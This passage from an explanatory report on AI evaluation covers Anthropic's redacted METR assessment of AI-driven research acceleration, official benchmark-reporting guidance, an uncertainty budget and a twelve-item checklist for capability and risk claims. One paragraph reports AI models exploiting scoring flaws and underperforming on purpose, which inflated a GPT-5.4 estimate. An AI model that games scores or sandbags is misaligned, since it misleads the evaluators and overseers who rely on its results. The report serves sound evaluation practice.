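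In early November, Anthropic told investors in the filing for its stock-market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, thought the company had already crossed it. On 10 November, Anthropic amended the filing to say it had met the threshold. It said it based this conclusion on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models".

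The policy allows this, since either observed or expected progress is enough. It is also a sensible precaution, like the one built into Anthropic's lower threshold for weapons. But forecasts are among the evidence Anthropic redacted from METR's report, so outsiders can't check what the company expects or how sure it is.

METR's public numbers don't settle whether Anthropic has also met the threshold on observed progress, because the interval from 1.5 to 2.8 includes two. The answer also depends on how much of the increase AI has to have caused. If progress has doubled and AI is responsible for 80% of the increase, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.8 times what it was. With Tadepalli's share of under half, that figure would be less than 1.5. Anthropic's wording, as Cotra summarises it, requires only that AI is a plausible explanation for the doubling, without specifying how much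 of it AI has to explain.

### Reporting on evidence that stays secret

Anthropic said the redactions were meant to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". McCandlish, who is also the company's responsible scaling officer, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show competitors how to go faster. If fast progress is dangerous, helping competitors speed up is a safety concern. But the secrecy also protects Anthropic's business, and someone who hasn't seen the evidence can't tell how much of it needed protection for safety reasons. METR recorded the company's reasons without endorsing them, and wrote that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

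An evaluator in this position can at least say what is missing and which conclusions depend on it. METR had negotiated the right to disclose both. Such disclosure lets readers distinguish the November assessment from METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, for which METR could state that companies had withheld nothing important to its conclusions except where the report said so. An evaluator can also state what it would have concluded from the public evidence alone. Readers would then know how much the secret evidence had raised or lowered the estimate.

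Developers can often publish an approximate figure when the exact one is too sensitive. The figure "fewer than 10²⁶ operations" was enough to correct outsiders without revealing how Anthropic trained any model. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes regular figures on how much AI research AI performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its compute.

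In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, the safety organisation Redwood Research asks Anthropic to publish the question used in any survey and how long people spent answering it. It also asks for the company's own estimate of the speed-up, with a precise definition, and an explanation of the reasoning, even if some of the evidence has to be redacted. Meeting these requests would reveal little to a competitor. Readers need to know which question the staff answered, because "How much faster do you work?" and "How much more research does the company complete?" could have very different answers.

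When readers can't check the evidence, it matters more that whoever did see it is independent. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its AI models for the work. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed their work. METR also admits that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticises redactions. Halfway through the assessment, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between capabilities and safety.

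A second review of the same evidence would help more than further disclosures about METR's review. Mowshowitz supports a proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic and read the full report. A government institute or another evaluator could also review the evidence, if it formed its own estimate before seeing METR's. If the two estimates of AI's share of the acceleration differed widely, the public would learn how uncertain the 80% figure is without seeing the secret data.

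Some secrets also become less sensitive once a competitor publishes its own. In November OpenAI released a chart of its pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before later stages of training. Kaplan responded in December with Anthropic's chart, which the company had kept private.

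## A reporting checklist for capability and risk claims

METR had to negotiate with Anthropic over what it could tell readers about the missing evidence. Several governments and one large developer offer evaluators guidance on more ordinary reporting problems. Most of it concerns benchmark scores, and much less of it covers how to get from a score to a claim about capability or risk.

### What official guidance covers

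In January 2026 NIST released AI 800-2, a voluntary draft guide to automated benchmark tests. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes the guide's three parts: choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the tests, and analysing and reporting the results. According to Smith's *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* (2026), NIST recommends confidence intervals or standard errors and warns against generalising beyond a benchmark's intended scope. According to Princeton University, NIST also suggests publishing both the total and the results for each question, which readers need to compare two AI models question by question.

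Government institutes from nine countries and the European Union built on that draft in July. In *Best Practice* (2026), the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends that evaluators record every setting they tried and discarded. It also warns them not to tune prompts on the questions used for the final score, and suggests reserving 20–30% of the questions for that score. This guards against overfitting prompts to the test, but scoring fewer questions increases the sampling error. On a test of 198 questions, at most 59 would count toward the final score, and the interval of ±5 points in the GPQA-Diamond example would grow to about ±9. The network adds that the number of questions reserved matters more than the percentage.

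The network's guide does not cover trials that measure how much an AI model helps people, or how to interpret results. In UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, network members agree that evaluators who make claims about real-world effects should state their reasoning and uncertainties explicitly, but the members don't explain how. NIST has since begun work on trials with people, and its *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) invites comments on a draft until 22 February.

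Canada's industry department, ISED, has published broader advice on behalf of the network. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?* proposes confidence intervals for almost all evaluations. If an AI model answers 83 of 100 questions correctly, for example, the 95% interval runs from 74% to 89%. ISED also wants evaluators to disclose their relationship with the developer and explain how people checked any automatic scoring.

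The European Union's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) is voluntary and has a safety chapter for developers of the most advanced general-purpose AI models. Developers who sign must show that their evaluations are reproducible, correct for the test conditions and informative about real use. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), they must also use elicitation that matches the abilities of likely attackers. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) adds that they must write scenarios of how each major risk could lead to harm. This requirement comes closest to addressing completeness uncertainty. Signatories' model reports must also describe foreseeable conditions under which their case for acceptable risk would no longer hold.

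California's SB 53, as enacted in 2025, requires large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments when they release a new frontier model. It forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they are reasonable and made in good faith. The law has no rule on how to express uncertainty. It defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, so if Kaplan's description of Anthropic's training is right, most Claude models released in 2026 may not meet the definition.

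OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) is most useful on errors in the response. It covers broken tasks and AI models that exploit flaws in the scoring, refuse tasks, already know the answers or underperform on purpose. These errors can be large. METR first estimated GPT-5.4's time horizon at about 13 hours, but the estimate fell to about 6 hours after METR excluded successes in which the AI model had exploited the scoring. In another test, raising the token budget from 10 million to 100 million improved performance by up to 59%, and performance was still rising. OpenAI recommends describing such a score as a lower bound.

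OpenAI's list of what a report should contain has no entry for statistical uncertainty, so an evaluator could follow the whole list and still publish a score without an interval.

The table shows what each document covers. The first row combines NIST's draft with the network's guide, and a dash means the document has no specific request about that source.

| Guidance | Response | Input | Parameters | Structure | Completeness |
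|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST and the network | Check scoring, cheating and faulty tasks | Use statistically sound human baselines | Standard errors or intervals | Justify that the test measures the ability | State what the test excludes |
| ISED | Explain how people checked automatic scoring | – | Intervals in almost all evaluations | Explain the choice of metric | General limitations |
| EU Code | Strong elicitation | – | Covered indirectly, through reproducibility | Show that results carry over to real use | Scenarios for each major risk |
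| SB 53 | – | – | – | Summary of the risk assessment | – |
| OpenAI | Five kinds of error, plus elicitation and budget | – | – | Explain how closely the test matches the claim | – |

The documents in the table cover inputs least, as did the papers that Simmonds and colleagues audited. More specialised standards, such as STREAM for chemical and biological tests and the documentation cards that Reuel and colleagues propose, fill some gaps. But none of the documents in the table offers a method for combining several sources of uncertainty into one range.

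### An uncertainty budget

Measurement laboratories have had a standard method for reporting uncertainty since 1993, set out in the *Guide to the Expression of Uncertainty in Measurement* (GUM). Their main tool is an uncertainty budget, a table with one line for each source of uncertainty. According to Princeton University, NIST's benchmark draft already draws on NIST's guide to measurement uncertainty, so the idea wouldn't be new to AI evaluators.

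Each line contains a standard uncertainty, which is the size of a typical error expressed as a standard deviation. An analyst can calculate it from repeated measurements, which the GUM calls a Type A evaluation. Without suitable data, the analyst can use other knowledge, such as a manufacturer's certificate or an expert's judgement, which the GUM calls a Type B evaluation. If an expert thinks an error could be up to *a* points in either direction, with every value equally likely, the standard uncertainty is *a*/√3.

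When the errors are independent, the analyst combines them by taking the root of the sum of squares:

u = √(u₁² + u₂² + u₃²)

Suppose a developer tests an AI model called Heron on 150 bug reports from small Python projects, with five attempts at each. Automatic tests accept 70% of its fixes. Engineers inspect 100 of the accepted fixes, each for a different bug, and find 10 unusable. The GUM tells analysts to correct for known errors before estimating the remaining uncertainty, so the developer lowers the success rate to 0.70 × 0.90, or 63%.

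| Source | How the developer estimated it | Standard uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Which bugs are in the test, and luck on each attempt | Statistics, from the results | 3.0 points |
| Share of accepted fixes that are usable | Statistics, from the 100 inspected fixes | 2.1 points |
| Wording of the prompt | Judgement: up to 6 points either way | 3.5 points |
| Combined | Root of the sum of squares | 5.1 points |

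The first line assumes a variance of 0.16 between bugs and 0.05 between attempts at the same bug, which gives an error of 3.4 points in the original score. The correction multiplies that by 0.90. In the second line, the share of usable fixes has a standard error of √(0.9 × 0.1 / 100), or 3 points, and this affects only the 70% that passed. The third line is 6/√3.

Doubling the combined figure gives a range of 53% to 73%, which should contain the true value about 95% of the time. Without the inspection or the budget, the developer would have reported 70% with an interval of about 63% to 77%. The corrected estimate is at the bottom of that interval.

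The budget also helps the developer decide what to work on next. Inspecting thousands more fixes would narrow the range only from ±10 points to about ±9, whereas halving the uncertainty about the prompt would narrow it to ±8.

The combined figure depends on the errors being independent. For two sources with a correlation r, the formula is

u² = u₁² + u₂² + 2r·u₁·u₂

If all three errors always went in the same direction, the developer would have to add them, giving a total of 8.6 points and a range of about 46% to 80%. The claim that Heron fixes more than half of such bugs would then be much less secure.

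Some errors multiply a result instead of adding to it, and analysts should combine these on a logarithmic scale. If the choice of tasks could change a time horizon by a factor of 2, and the shape of the curve could change it by a factor of 1.5, the combined factor is about 2.2, not their product, 3.

A budget works less well for errors in structure and completeness. The developer could add a line for the difference between 150 bugs in small projects and an engineer's usual work, but would have little basis for the number. NUREG-1855, the nuclear guidance, uses safety margins and monitoring to deal with gaps that nobody can estimate.

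### Twelve items

The checklist below combines the guidance described above with a few additions, marked "new" in the last column. The minimum answers mostly use information an evaluator already has, but the fuller ones may need more tests or analysis.

| Item | Minimum answer | Fuller answer | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Claim | State the exact claim, the test and the version of the AI model | Define the wider set of tasks, users or conditions that the claim covers | ISED, OpenAI |
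| 2. Response | Describe the scoring, elicitation and computing budget | Estimate scoring errors from human checks and correct for them | Network, OpenAI |
| 3. Inputs | Identify any human times, human scores or compute figures that are estimates | Give each a range and show how it affects the result | Simmonds and colleagues |
| 4. Parameters | Give an interval or standard error for each headline number | Use a method that suits the sample size, and publish results for each task | NIST, ISED |
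| 5. Structure | Write out the steps from the result to the claim | Try an alternative at the weakest step | Simmonds and colleagues |
| 6. Missing pathways | List the known omissions | Bound each one or narrow the claim, and add a margin for unknown ones | NUREG-1855 |
| 7. Coverage of the interval | Say what the interval covers and what stayed fixed | Publish an uncertainty budget | New for AI claims; the budget comes from the GUM |
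| 8. Alternatives tried | Give the number of prompts, settings and analyses tried | Report the result of each, including discarded ones | Network |
| 9. Sources without a number | Name each one and the likely direction of its effect | Add a rough size, and explain why there is no number | Simmonds and colleagues |
| 10. Hidden evidence | Say what is missing, why, and who paid for the evaluation | State what the public evidence alone supports, and have an outsider check the rest | SB 53, ISED; fuller answer new |
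| 11. Reversal | Name a result that would have changed the conclusion | Publish a list before testing, and say when the conclusion expires | STREAM, EU Code |
| 12. Headline | Put the range beside the number in the summary | Repeat it in announcements, with the largest source that has no number | EPIFORGE, Simmonds and colleagues; announcements new |

Item 4 includes the sample size because the usual formula for an error bar fails on small tests. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) argue in *Position* that the formula works for thousands of questions but not for the small, specialised benchmarks that evaluators increasingly use. If an AI agent completes ten out of ten tasks, the formula gives an error of zero, yet an agent with a true success rate of 70% would still get a perfect score about 3% of the time.

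Evaluators need item 8 because choosing the best of many results biases the score upward. Suppose ten prompts are equally good, and each one's score has an independent random error of 3 points. The best of the ten scores will be about 4.6 points too high on average. An evaluator who picks the best prompt should test it again on new questions.

For risk claims, items 5, 6 and 11 will usually matter most. A developer with a precise estimate of how much an AI model helps beginners should give the interval and say that it doesn't cover the rest of the reasoning behind the risk claim.

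The last item is for readers who make decisions without reading the full report. The Box Commons' *Comment on NIST AI 800-2* (2026) objects that NIST aims its advice on qualified claims mainly at technical readers, even though insurers already use evaluation data to set prices. An insurer deciding whether to cover a company's use of Heron may see only the announcement.

### The checklist for one claim

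Heron's developer wants to announce that it "fixes 70% of software bugs". A completed checklist might look like this:

| Item | Answer |
|---|---|
| 1. Claim | Heron 2.1 produces a usable fix for more than half of routine bugs in small Python projects |
| 2. Response | Automatic tests accepted 70% of fixes. Engineers found 10 of 100 accepted fixes unusable, so our estimate is 63%. Each attempt had a budget of 2 million tokens |
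| 3. Inputs | None. The claim doesn't compare Heron with people |
| 4. Parameters | The standard uncertainty from the choice of bugs and luck on each attempt is 3.0 points. The appendix lists the results for each bug |
| 5. Structure | We assume the 150 bugs are typical of small projects. Giving each project equal weight, instead of each bug, lowers the estimate to 60% |
| 6. Missing pathways | We did not test large projects, other languages or vague bug reports, so the claim excludes them. We did not check whether fixes create security problems |
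| 7. Coverage of the interval | The range covers the choice of bugs, luck on each attempt, the inspection and the prompt. The engineers' standard for a usable fix stayed the same |
| 8. Alternatives tried | Six prompts, tested on 50 other bugs, scored from 61% to 72%. We used the simplest, which scored 66% |
| 9. Sources without a number | Nobody inspected the fixes that the automatic tests rejected, so 63% may be slightly low. Heron may have seen similar bugs in training, so it may also be too high |
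| 10. Hidden evidence | The bug reports are private, to keep them out of training data. We have published three examples. We ran and paid for the test ourselves |
| 11. Reversal | Before testing, we decided to drop the claim if the range extended below 50%. A new version of Heron will need a new test |
| 12. Headline | "Heron produced usable fixes for about 63% of routine bugs in small Python projects (plausible range 53–73%). It may have seen similar bugs in training, which would make this figure too high." |

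The claim barely holds. If each project were weighted equally and the uncertainty stayed the same, the range would be 50% to 70%, right at the limit the developer had set. A reader who saw only "fixes 70% of software bugs" would not know the result was so close.

The answers also give critics something specific to test. They could, for example, inspect the rejected fixes or try Heron on bugs discovered after its training ended. If Heron's success rate were much lower on those bugs, the warning in the headline would prove to be the most important part of the announcement.

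### Cost, secrecy and false precision

Most of the minimum answers don't require new experiments, so a developer with little time before releasing an AI model can still give them. The evaluator should already know what stayed fixed and which prompts the team tried. ISED wants disclosure to be proportionate to an AI system's possible impact, so a small email-summarising tool wouldn't need a full uncertainty budget. The network leaves open which steps evaluators with little money should prioritise.

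A contributor to the blog discussion *Ilan Strauss and Tim O'Reilly ask* (2025) recalls a study of older machine-learning benchmarks in which the choice of test questions was the largest source of variation. An evaluator can estimate this variation from existing results with little extra work. But the study predates today's AI agents, whose scores can depend heavily on their tools and computing budget. For these agents, an evaluator who can run only one more experiment might learn more by increasing the computing budget than by repeating a run with the same settings.

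Security is a better reason for leaving things out, because a full answer to item 8 might include prompts that get past an AI model's safeguards. ISED suggests different versions for the public, for trusted bodies such as governments, and for the developer. The public version could give the number of prompts and their effect on the score without printing the prompts. If the questions are dangerous, evaluators can describe how they wrote and checked them, and perhaps include invented examples.

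ISED doesn't list commercial secrecy as a reason for withholding details. California's SB 53 lets developers redact trade secrets, but they must describe and justify the redaction as far as they can without revealing the secret, and keep the full text for five years. The minimum answer to item 10 is therefore close to what California already requires.

A budget can also create false precision. The "6 points either way" for Heron's prompt is a judgement based on six prompts, yet it contributes more than either of the calculated lines. Once it is part of "53–73%", readers can't tell how much of the range is guesswork. The developer should also publish the range without that line, about ±7 points instead of ±10. If experts can't agree on even a rough range for a source, that source belongs in item 9.

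### Whether checklists change practice

Evaluators could also fill in every item with empty phrases. ISED warns that rigid templates may encourage gaming, and UK AISI reports that members of the network could not agree on how flexible templates should be. Other fields have tried reporting checklists, with mixed results.

Medical journals have used CONSORT, a checklist for reports of randomised trials, since 1996. A 2012 Cochrane review by Turner and colleagues combined 50 evaluations of the checklist, covering more than 16,000 trials. One item concerns whether the people recruiting patients could have known which treatment the next patient would get. In journals that endorsed CONSORT, 45% of trials described this adequately, compared with 22% in other journals. Reporting was more complete in the endorsing journals on 25 of 27 measures, though only five of the differences were statistically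 significant.

Journals choose whether to endorse CONSORT, and those that do may have been more careful anyway. Few of the evaluations adjusted for such differences. Even in the endorsing journals, more than half of the trials did not adequately describe a basic safeguard against bias.

A randomised experiment gives less reason for optimism. Hair, Macleod and Sena reported in 2019 on 1,689 manuscripts about animal research submitted to the journal *PLOS ONE*. The journal asked a random half of the authors to complete the ARRIVE checklist, which covers details such as how researchers housed the animals. No paper in either group met the whole checklist. Reporting clearly improved on only one item, housing and care, from 52% to 74%.

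The machine-learning conference NeurIPS also introduced a checklist in 2019, along with a policy encouraging authors to share their code. Pineau and colleagues later reported that the share of accepted papers with code rose from under half to nearly three-quarters, though the policy may explain more of that rise than the checklist does. But 36% of submissions marked error bars as not applicable on the checklist. NeurIPS has required a checklist with a question about error bars since 2021, yet Bean and colleagues found few uncertainty estimates in benchmark papers up to 2024.

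Simply asking for a completed checklist therefore seems to change little. Requiring informative answers might work better, because "the error probably makes the score too high" is harder to write without thinking than "yes" or "not applicable". Someone also has to compare the answers with the evidence. Developers who sign the EU Code must submit their model reports before release and keep them up to date, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, so European officials could check at least a sample of the answers. Outside evaluators with access to a developer's data could check the rest, starting with what the interval covers and what the original evaluators tried and discarded, since readers can hardly check either themselves.
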